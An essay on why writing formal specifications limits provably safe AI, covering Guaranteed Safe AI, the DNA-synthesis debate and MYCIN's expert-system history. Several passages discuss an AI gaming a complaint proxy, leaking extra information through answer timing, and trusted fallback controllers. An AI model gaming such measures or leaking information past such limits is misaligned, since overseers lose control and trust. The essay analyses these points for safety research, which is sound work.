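# Specification Translation as the Bottleneck in Formal Approaches to AI Safety

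## The specification problem and the argument from expert systems

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system must do and proving that it does so. Engineers use them on microchips, aircraft systems and network software, and some researchers now want to use them on artificial intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of proposals that combine a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings, a written safety requirement, and a tool that proves the system meets the requirement in those surroundings. Such a proof is attractive because it covers every case, including those no tester thought of, but someone must first write the requirement in mathematics.

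A *formal specification* is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must or must not do. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a formal specification. Some tools search for the proof themselves, such as the verifier built into the programming language Dafny. The programmer attaches a "contract" to each piece of code, listing what the code may assume when it starts and what must hold when it finishes, and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies it. With a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system supplies the proof and the software checks every step. The checker is a small program, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. Proof assistants therefore suit language models, because if a model produces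 an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

*Validation* means judging whether a specification matches what people meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recalls the usual slogan, which goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm in 1984. Verification checks whether the builders built the product right, and validation checks whether they built the right product. NASA's engineering handbook makes the same distinction and assigns different evidence to each. Verification shows that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements document. Validation compares the product with what customers and users expected, in the setting where they will use it. *Specification translation*, the step from an informal requirement to a formal specification, lies between the two. If a mistake enters at this step, the product can pass verification completely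 and still be wrong.

### A sorting program that meets its specification

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it as "the output is in order", meaning that out[i] ≤ out[j] for any two positions i < j in the output. Amster and colleagues point out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. An empty list has no two positions, so no pair can be out of order, and the program can be proved to meet the specification.

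The obvious repairs take a few attempts to get right. Take the input 3, 1, 3:

| Clauses in the specification | A wrong output that still meets them |
|---|---|
| In order | an empty list |
| In order; same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order; same length; every output number occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order; every number occurs as often in the output as in the input | none: only 1, 3, 3 fits |

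The clause in the last row requires that count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v. Together with the ordering clause, it determines the output completely, so any program that meets both clauses sorts its input.

The first specification is mathematically consistent, and programs can meet it. It is missing a clause only if its author wanted something more. Someone compiling an index may want each entry once, in order, so 3, 1, 3 should become 1, 3, and the clause that repaired the sorting specification would be an error. The formal text does not show whether its author wanted to keep repeated entries. Ordinary requests are often ambiguous in the same way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of "remove duplicates", which could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4, depending on whether the user wants to keep one copy of the 2 or none.

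Even experts miss simple omissions in specifications. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that every item in the result appear in both inputs and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared items. An automated method caught the error. It takes known pairs of input and correct output, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. This is useful, and it shows that omissions can be found without a person inspecting the formula. But the method relies on test pairs to capture what the specification was meant to require, and somebody had to say which outputs were correct.

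Amster and colleagues built a larger collection of such failures. It includes 182 Dafny items in which the contract and the English requirement disagree because someone altered one of them, yet all 182 pass verification.

### The bottleneck, then and now

The specification bottleneck is named after an earlier problem with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that imitated a specialist's judgement by applying if–then rules. MYCIN did this for blood infections and XCON for computer orders. To get the rules, engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote down the answers, ran the program, showed the specialist its mistakes and asked for corrections. The software that chained the rules together was easier to build. Most of a system's power came from the rules, and by the late 1970s researchers at Stanford were calling the acquisition of that knowledge the bottleneck in building expert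 systems. This *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck* was due partly to cost and partly to *tacit knowledge*, which a skilled person can use but cannot fully put into words.

The same word later appeared in aerospace, where Rozier's 2016 invited talk and paper, *Specification*, called specification "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying and validating autonomous systems. The paper's figures come from studies that applied model checking to an automated air traffic control system. In model checking, a program explores everything a model of the system can do and compares it with the specification. In the first study, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the computer checked them in under 10 hours. A follow-up study compared many possible designs. Preparation took over 1,000 person-hours and produced 1,620 combinations of model and specification, which the computer verified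 in about five minutes each, or about 135 hours in total.

Rozier's hours for the inputs cover both the model of the system and its requirements, and Rozier does not split the hours between them. In model checking, the proof also takes almost no human effort. With a proof assistant, the proof long took more work than the specification, and Kleppmann says that writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. The air traffic figures therefore describe the work that remains when a machine does the proving. Kleppmann expects AI to take over the proving for software in general, and expects the difficulty to then move to the specification.

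Rozier also reports that some critical systems at NASA never had a set of requirements that a formal-methods researcher would recognise. Teams on other projects wrote theirs only at the testing stage, too late to guide the design. Where requirements did exist early, a single sentence might mix how the system is built, how it should behave and why it complies with some rule. Late requirements are expensive. By one estimate that Rozier cites, 70% of faults enter in the early design phases, and removing a fault at the end costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it during those phases.

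Better specifications are also hard to obtain. Designers can learn to write them, but this takes long training. Software can extract them from English documents, but it is hard to measure how closely the result matches the designers' intentions. Software can also infer them from existing code. In that case, as Rozier remarks, the code has become the specification, and the method doesn't help a project that has no code yet.

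Judging quality is hard too. Rozier lists four automated "sanity checks":

- *Satisfiability*: can anything meet the specification at all?
- *Realizability*: can some system meet it whatever its surroundings do?
- *Vacuity*: does it hold only because some part of it never comes into play?
- *Coverage*: does it leave parts of the system's behaviour unexamined?

Rozier discusses these checks for a logic of events in time, but the ideas carry over to the sorting example. The faulty specification passes the satisfiability and realizability checks. A vacuity check would flag the program that returns an empty list, since the ordering condition has no pairs to apply to, but it would pass a program that always returns 1, 2, 3. A coverage check might show that the specification never mentions the input, but somebody would still have to decide whether that omission was a mistake.

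### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case that the expert systems' bottleneck will return in AI safety runs as follows:

1. A proof guarantees only what the specification says.
2. People describe the harms that matter in informal terms.
3. No proof shows that a formal statement captures an informal intention.
4. Judging whether it does has been slow, incomplete and in constant need of revision, and better proof search does not speed it up.

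If all four hold, specification translation will limit what formal approaches can deliver, however good the provers become.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and the 182 verified but faulty Dafny items illustrate it. The premise also applies to assumptions about the environment. For example, a proof that a vehicle stops in time on a dry road does not show that it will stop in time on ice.

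The second premise is about the subject matter. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone would write a specification requiring that AI systems not exploit human psychology. "Exploit" has no agreed mathematical definition. Even network protocols, a much simpler subject, are hard to specify. *It Takes a Village* (2025) reports that their designers rarely state the complete set of properties they expect a protocol to have, which makes complete verification effectively impossible. But the premise is not true of every danger. A parser, a program that reads incoming data, is a security risk if it mishandles memory, and memory safety has an exact definition. Lahiri reports that a system named 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats. The two sides disagree in large part about how much of the risk from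 AI resembles the parser and how much resembles the exploitation of human psychology.

The classic source for the third premise is a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. When given a precise definition that was supposed to match a vague intuition, he asked, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, opens its attack on program verification with this question. A proof connects formal statements to other formal statements, and an intention is not a formal statement. A new specification can be proved equivalent to a trusted one, but somebody had to write the trusted one, and it needs the same scrutiny. I think this premise is correct but weaker than it may sound, because people may still be able to judge quickly and well whether a specification matches an intention, as most readers can with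 the sorting program once they have seen the empty list.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth premise, a claim about history and practice, and the second half of that premise is too strong. When a specification is too strict or contradicts itself, attempts to prove things about it fail, and the failure helps locate the problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code in Lean, found that the language model Claude's attempts to write proofs sometimes exposed defects in machine-written specifications that an equivalence check had missed. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Search can still help if someone directs it at this problem. Amster and colleagues describe a system, AlphaVerus, that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each specification. Such a tool would immediately find the program that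 returns an empty list, but someone would still have to know what sorting is for to decide that an empty list is unacceptable.

### Where the analogy may fail

Even if specification translation is hard, its difficulty may differ from that of extracting a physician's knowledge in at least three ways.

A safety rule may be far narrower than the expertise an expert system has to encode. MYCIN needed enough rules to reach a diagnosis and recommend drugs, whereas a rule that an AI agent must never delete a backup requires no theory of good system administration. Partial specifications are also useful in ordinary engineering. *It Takes a Village* recommends them for testing protocol implementations even where full verification is infeasible. However, a narrow rule gives a narrow guarantee, and a collection of narrow rules may not cover the harm that actually occurs.

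Unlike a diagnosis, which is either right or wrong, a safety rule can also err on the side of caution. It can forbid some harmless actions as long as it forbids all the harmful ones, so its author doesn't need to find the exact boundary between them. This seems to me the most promising of the three differences, but it has limits. A system can satisfy a rule that forbids everything by doing nothing, as in the empty list example. And even a generous boundary around "exploiting human psychology" requires some idea of what counts as exploitation.

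Finally, machines may now be able to draft specifications, which they could not do for the builders of expert systems. Lahiri cites an experiment on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, in which conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. Lahiri still calls validation the central bottleneck, arguing that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Machines have begun to help with validation too. Amster and colleagues asked language models whether requirements and formal statements agreed. The strongest model, given both texts in a single query, scored between 91% and 95% when its accuracy on matching pairs was averaged with its accuracy on mismatched pairs. The requirements were textbook programming exercises and competition mathematics, where there is little dispute about what the author meant.

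## What proposals for provably safe AI require someone to specify

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest case for controlling AI by mathematical proof. However intelligent a machine becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore use the work of machines they do not trust, as long as they check a proof before anything happens. The basic unit of the scheme is the *provably compliant system*, meaning any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets certain formal specifications. More specific terms build on it:

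- *Proof-carrying code* is software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification.
- *Provably compliant hardware* is a device that provably meets one, such as a lock that opens only for the right key, or a processor that refuses to run code without a proof.
- A *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks each action of a drone, factory or DNA synthesiser against a formal rule before allowing it.
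- A *provable meta-contract* governs how people create and change the other contracts. It might hold a voting procedure or, at the highest level, basic human values that every contract must respect.

These definitions leave the content of the specification open. One sentence is enough to specify a lock, but nobody has a comparable sentence for basic human values.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide creating proof-carrying code into four steps: discover the algorithm, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. They want humans to control the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure that it leaves out nothing desirable. People would need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. AI systems have since become very strong at proving theorems,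 and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing the specification, the step that Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control.

They also argue that no other route offers a guarantee. By Gödel's completeness theorem, whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. The argument requires a safety property that someone has already stated, such as "nobody logs in without valid credentials". To apply it to "the system never harms anyone", someone would first have to define harm in terms of the axioms.

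Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether provable safety is premature while nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans". They answer that it isn't, because proving easily specified properties, especially in cybersecurity, would already bring large gains. Their examples include AI software that stops running after an expiry date, and chips that work only in certain places or only while a regulator keeps issuing them digital tokens. But they also want AI that never lies and never invents bioweapons. They leave open which ethical principles, from Asimov's laws of robotics to the OECD's principles for AI, can be made precise enough to serve as specifications. Their open questions include even the principle of least privilege, a standard rule of computer security. It allows each program only the access that its legitimate purpose requires, and "legitimate purpose" does not yet have a formal definition.

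### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the 17 authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse. The paper calls the mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings the *world model*, the written requirement the *safety specification*, and the proving tool the *verifier*. A guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce under three conditions:

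1. The specification encodes the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative assurance, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges on the right answer.
3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs towards including too many possibilities.

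An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. A world model m takes the current state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because people may not know the right probabilities. The specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

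Suppose ψ(π, m) is the highest probability, across all the distributions in the model, that a delivery drone comes within two metres of a person during a flight. The verifier finds that this number lies between 0 and 0.00002. If the permissible set is everything below 0.0001, the drone passes. Someone had to choose the two metres, the single flight and the 0.0001, and had to decide what counts as a person in the model. A drone that keeps its distance but drops a parcel on someone would also pass, because ψ covers only how close the drone comes to people.

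The world model makes it possible to state requirements about outcomes. Without one, a specification can only restrict which outputs the system gives for which inputs, and most harms depend on what happens after the output. The world model also adds to the work of specification, because a specification can refer only to things the model represents. If the drone's model doesn't represent parcels, the specification can't include a rule about falling parcels.

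The paper includes a simple calculation for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90% for ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000. The calculation does not cover mistakes in the specification. To partly address these, the paper suggests using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them.

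### Eight levels of specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of obtaining a specification by how much safety each would give if it worked. They ask very different things of people:

| Level | What serves as the specification | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | Judge the system's behaviour without a written rule |
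| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Write the rule and trust the interpretation |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Pick properties simple enough to formalise, and formalise them |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Write the formula and judge whether the networks learned the right concepts |
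| 5 | A formal specification that AI builds from parts | Audit every part |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Formalise broad notions, with substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Settle what people want and formalise all of it |

The paper sorts these approaches into those that count as guaranteed safe AI, those that may count depending on details, and those that fall short. Level 0 cannot meet the definition, which requires a specification. Level 1 has a similar problem, since the judges' verdicts on behaviour they have seen do not give a verifier a formula for judging unseen behaviour. Level 7 goes far beyond the definition, which requires a specification that covers society's criteria of acceptable risk, not everything people might want. Critics who say that guaranteed safe AI must first solve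 all of ethics are therefore objecting to something the framework does not require.

A Level 3 specification can support a real guarantee, but only about a narrow property. The paper recommends such properties as early targets because they would be useful soon and need no complex specification.

Translation is less obvious in the middle of the scale. At Level 2, the AI system translates the rule each time it interprets it, and nobody gets a formal statement to inspect. At Level 4, the formula might require a robot arm to stop whenever a person is within reach, while a neural network determines what counts as a person. A proof about this formula covers only what the network classifies as a person. If the network misses someone crouching under a blanket, the arm can hit them without violating the specification.

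At Level 5, people read a specification instead of writing one. Reading is usually quicker but not always reliable. In Lahiri's example, expert reviewers overlooked the empty list.

One of the paper's sample applications, a medical diagnosis agent, closely resembles an expert system. Its specification calls for precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and its world model describes human physiology and disease. The builders of MYCIN struggled to extract even a small part of that knowledge from specialists. The AI system may learn medicine by any method, but somebody still has to supply the medical knowledge that the verifier will check it against. For an application like this, the framework moves the bottleneck from the program to the world model and the specification.

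### Harm, proxies and learned rules

Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of the critics' case about open-ended settings. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If "harmful" refers to actual consequences, the world model has to predict what people will do with the advice and what will happen as a result. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. "Harmful" is also vague in both versions, since people sometimes disagree about whether anyone was harmed. In an appendix, they sketch a definition of harm in terms of cause and effect, but admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

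One shortcut is to use a *proxy*, a measurable condition that stands in for a concept that is hard to define. For the chatbot, a proxy for harm might be the number of complaints from users. Complaints may track harm well in ordinary use, but a system that aims to reduce them can do so by discouraging people from complaining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper concludes that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially when the system is good at planning.

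A safety rule can still err on the side of caution. A conservative condition may forbid many safe things, but it has to guarantee safety, unlike complaints, which only correlate with harm and could stop doing so. The paper's example is requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such a condition is hard to game if it does imply safety, but someone has to establish that it does.

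The framework also requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A system told to keep the probability of a collision below one in a million can stop once it meets that target, so it has less reason to seek strange or extreme ways of avoiding collisions than a system told to make them as rare as possible. The first system may still meet its target through a loophole.

Another possibility is to learn the specification from human behaviour. In *reward learning*, software infers a numerical measure of what people want from what they do or choose. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data are not enough to determine that measure uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. Someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy exercise or fear lifts, and watching them climb more stairs will not show which is true. The methods are also sensitive to assumptions about how behaviour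 reflects preferences. The result is usually a neural network that nobody can read, which removes one of the main attractions of a formal specification.

The paper also gives some reasons for optimism. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car not to hit anything, even though nobody can do the same for its software recognising every object correctly. AI systems could also criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two of them give different results. The paper also notes that most other approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so they share this difficulty. That is fair, but a bad specification does more damage to an approach that promises a guarantee than to one that promises an improvement.

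### DNA synthesis, in a broad and a narrow version

Most of the later dispute turned on one example, machines that make DNA to order. The proposals describe two quite different requirements for them.

In the broad version, the machine cannot make any harmful sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine biochemical design systems that refuse to produce a design unless it is "provably safe for humans". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a similar example, in which the specification calls for rejecting every sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. It also calls for accepting sequences that promote health. The logical form of the prohibition is simple:

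for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is not harmful.

The last word is hard to define because a definition has to settle which effects count, in whom, at what dose and in combination with what else. The phrase "could use" extends the definition to anything a buyer might later do with the product. The world model for this example has to relate molecular structure to disease, and the paper notes that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

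In the narrow version, also from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the machine "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Now the requirement is:

for every sequence s on list L, the machine never makes s.

Specifying that a DNA synthesizer must not make listed sequences requires the list, a rule for what counts as a match, and a model of the machine. It doesn't require a theory of disease, because the experts who drew up the list have already applied theirs. As a toy example, if the list contains only ATGCCA, a machine that makes ATGCCT complies, even though changing one letter may not change what the sequence does. A machine that makes ATG and CCA as separate orders also complies, and the buyer may be able to join them. A looser matching rule can catch such cases, but then a biologist has to decide which variants are still dangerous.

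The narrow version also omits any pathogen not on the list. This is a serious gap, because the attack that Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent begins with terrorists using AI to design a virus.

Two other versions came up in the debate. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote that the proposal had always assumed a list of *permitted* sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up, and that the machine would refuse everything else. Nora Ammann, who wrote that response and co-wrote the framework, proposed a test for viruses. Software would compare every protein that a sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let a virus into the cell. If no pair could, the virus could not infect anyone.

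| Version | What someone must specify | What it leaves out or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful sequence | Harm to human health, for all sequences and uses | Nothing, if anyone can write it |
| No listed pathogen | A list and a matching rule | New pathogens, and variants that the matching rule misses |
| Only permitted sequences | A list and a procedure for adding to it | Every useful sequence that the board has not yet approved |
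| No sequence that enables viral entry | The relevant proteins and a model of how they interact | Toxins, and some helpful gene therapies |

The list of permitted sequences is probably the best of these for a near-term guarantee. It covers new pathogens without requiring a definition of "pathogen", because the board judges harm and only its verdict is formalised. The proof then only has to show that the machine obeys the list and that nobody can tamper with it. The drawbacks are that biologists must wait for approval of every new sequence and that the guarantee is only as good as the board's decisions. Ammann's test would need less case-by-case human judgement but far more science. Ammann says that building a full defence on it is beyond current capabilities, and that testing only for the ability to bind to human proteins would also flag many useful drugs.

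### Dickson's critique and the replies

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticized the broad version. He argued that proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, as quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software, but this did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective.

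For DNA, Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Ammann answers that precise prediction does require something like this, but a guarantee does not. Showing that a virus cannot enter a cell is enough to show that it cannot infect anyone, and this doesn't require predicting how often a patient would cough. This is a good reply to the claim that only a full simulation will do, because Ammann replaced "harm" with a narrower property that implies safety from one kind of harm.

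Much of Dickson's argument concerns the world model, but some of it applies directly to specification. To prove that a chatbot never misinforms people, someone would have to define misinformation, and it is unclear whether the definition should include a genuine photograph that misleads because it is presented out of context. Dickson also argued that AI helps mostly with proving, while the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification. If only superintelligent AI can overcome those difficulties, the help will come too late.

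Some of the framework's defenders thought Dickson had misread it. Martinez Suñe objected that it does not guarantee a failure rate of zero, since a specification may itself refer to probabilities and the guarantee may be a bound on the chance of failure. This correctly answers the charge that the framework offers certainty, but even with a bound of one in a million, somebody still has to define the event whose probability is bounded. Another commenter complained that Dickson had criticised a proposal to prove arbitrary DNA safe when the actual proposal was to check narrower questions, and cited the line about "certain pathogens". But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also contains the broader example, so readers could reasonably take either as the proposal.

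Omohundro's more ambitious reply was that engineers can design systems so that verification is possible, and so do not have to verify arbitrary ones. Omohundro also expected AI to translate textbooks, manuals and scientific articles into formal models, until most engineering knowledge was in a form that proof assistants could use. One example was bridge design, where engineers already have explicit design rules and tables of material properties, and build bridges that last. A proof assistant could hold those rules, and an AI system could prove that its design follows them.

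Another participant answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably make it fall while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued for formal models of the adversary as well. The objection matters for any plan to get specifications by translating existing rulebooks, because even a perfect translation would preserve the gaps that well-meaning engineers fill with judgement. An AI system searching for the cheapest design that passes might find those gaps without intending harm.

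### A bug in someone else's server

A commenter in the same debate described a requirement that is hard to specify even though it involves only software. The program must never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet through a series of ordinary, innocent-looking requests. It is unclear how anyone would write this down. By contrast, proofs can already show that a program never writes past the end of its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. A proof that a program does exactly what its designers want, whatever inputs an attacker sends, is harder but conceivable.

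The commenter argued that protecting the world from a program is much harder to specify than protecting the program from the world, because whoever writes the specification needs to know all the ways in which the rest of the world can break. Forbidding the program to affect anything outside itself would make it useless. A list of known dangerous requests would miss those that trigger an unknown bug in the server. Including the server's full code would cover only that server, and the program may meet thousands of others.

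One way to avoid specifying which requests to a server are dangerous is to rebuild the server and prove that it behaves correctly on every input, so that no request is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro favour this approach when they call for safety in the infrastructure around AI as well as in the AI itself. The new server still needs a specification of its intended behaviour, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to infer from the old code and refine with the people who use the system. Their input is essential because a specification inferred from the old code alone would include its mistakes.

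The same strategy does not work for DNA or manipulation, because nobody can rebuild the human body to tolerate every DNA sequence or human psychology to resist manipulation. When people can redesign the thing at risk, the specification can describe that thing, which they understand. Otherwise, the specification has to describe everything that might damage it or permit only a short list of things known to be harmless.

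### Which problems the approach is for

Ammann defends a more limited version of guaranteed safe AI than Tegmark and Omohundro do, one suited to domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, rather than problems that depend heavily on what individual people do. Ammann excludes chatbots because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". In suitable domains, a specification has to define which states of the system are acceptable, but does not have to describe human preferences. For a grid, engineers can define much of what is acceptable with limits on quantities they already measure. A separate requirement can cover performance, so the controller must reach its goal while avoiding unacceptable states.

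Ammann also proposes pairing an advanced AI system, which runs the process, with a simpler, trusted controller that stands by. The verifier checks only that the process stays in states from which the simple controller could return it to safety. If the next steps would take the process outside those states, the simple controller takes over. This shortens the period over which the advanced system's behavior has to be proved safe. It saves less work on the specification than Ammann suggests, because checking that the process can be returned to safety still requires someone to specify which states are safe.

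A stronger point in favour of Ammann's version is that outsiders can read the specification and argue about it, which they cannot do with whatever a neural network has absorbed from its training. This lets more people look for errors, though it does not guarantee that the specification is correct.

A commenter on Ammann's response attempted the hardest case, a rule against exploiting human psychology. The commenter started from Ammann's suggestion that an AI system should have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter proposed treating people as safe from manipulation as long as a system has sent them fewer than N bits of this kind. This rule avoids having to define exploitation. However, the commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and noted that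 the system might send extra information through the time or energy it takes to answer. The rule would also limit the system to questions with a single provable answer, which excludes most of what people use chatbots for.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, describes the general problem using four levels: *properties*, the things that should always or never be true; the *specification*, which describes what the system does; the *implementation*, which does it; and *reality*. There is a substantial gap between each level and the next. For the delivery drone, the property might be that nobody gets hurt, the specification that it stays two metres from people, the implementation its flight software, and reality a windy street. A proof about the software connects the specification to the implementation. Specification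 translation has to connect the properties to the specification, and the world model has to connect the implementation to reality.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that adding a world model and a safety specification only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches the world, and would rather spend the time asking directly which threats are worrying and why they might or might not come about. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses the DNA proposal as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". That is a fair response to the broad version, but Omohundro's list of permitted sequences doesn't require such progress. Moving the problem can also be worthwhile if the new problem is easier to inspect. For example, once the assumption that the wind stays below a certain speed is written down, engineers can check it during the flight.

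A reply to Ammann, apparently also from Hatfield-Dodds, called the programme "vaporware". Its more damaging complaint was that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains that exclude natural language when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. Different people often make the two claims, but the case for the whole programme needs both to be true of the same systems. Defenders answered that the framework was less than a year old, and that projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, and others would test it.

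Ammann responds that many narrow applications could together be important. Verified software for power grids and water supplies would limit what a hostile AI system, or a person using one, could destroy. This is plausible for attacks on infrastructure, but much less so for harms that reach people through conversation. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks where someone can prove that an AI system's answer is correct and unique, but no one in the discussion gave an estimate.

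## Expert systems: extracting rules from specialists

The builders of expert systems left detailed records of how they turned a specialist's judgement into rules and what went wrong. Their programs separated the *knowledge base*, which held the rules, from the *inference engine*, which applied them and prompted the user for missing facts. The engine contained no medical or chemical knowledge, so engineers could reuse it. They built PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, by supplying MYCIN's engine with new rules.

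The person who filled the knowledge base was the *knowledge engineer*. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book about the project, explains that the hardest part came first, when engineer and specialist had to settle which concepts the rules would use. After that they worked in a loop:

1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
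3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken.
4. If something has, the two discuss it and return to step 1.
5. The specialist tries new cases until a problem appears.
6. If many cases pass without a problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

In the early years, much of the time went to work outside this loop, because specialists kept bringing up kinds of knowledge the program could not yet represent.

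### How a MYCIN rule fires

MYCIN's builders later extended it from blood infections to meningitis, and its knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 036 as a typical one:

IF the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups. Anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen, and *Bacteroides* is a group of bacteria common in the gut. The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, the specialist's estimate, on a scale from −1 to 1, of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

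The engine worked backwards from a goal. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's blood. The engine collects every rule that draws a conclusion about an organism's identity, including Rule 036, and discards those that known facts already exclude. Rule 036 stays because the laboratory has reported gram-negative rods, but a report of round bacteria would have excluded it. The rule also requires a fact about oxygen that nobody has entered, so finding that fact becomes a new goal. The engine tries the rules that could establish it and, if they give no answer, asks the doctor.

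Suppose the answer is "anaerobic", with certainty 0.8. A set of conditions is only as certain as its least certain member, so the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in favour of *Bacteroides*. Positive contributions x and y from two rules combine as x + y(1 − x), so a second rule contributing 0.5 would raise the total to 0.74.

An early version of MYCIN let the user type a new rule in near-English. The program translated the rule into code, then back into English for the user to approve. This could catch translation errors, but it could not show whether the rule was medically sound or how it would interact with hundreds of others.

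### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The judges in an earlier test of MYCIN knew which advice came from the program, which made the results hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a 1979 test that hid the source of the advice. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from one county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients actually received made a tenth set. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

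| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the choice (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 to the best faculty specialist's 50. Ten cases are also very few. Still, the result shows that rules from interviews can produce better than a beginner's performance, at least for choosing drugs from a written summary.

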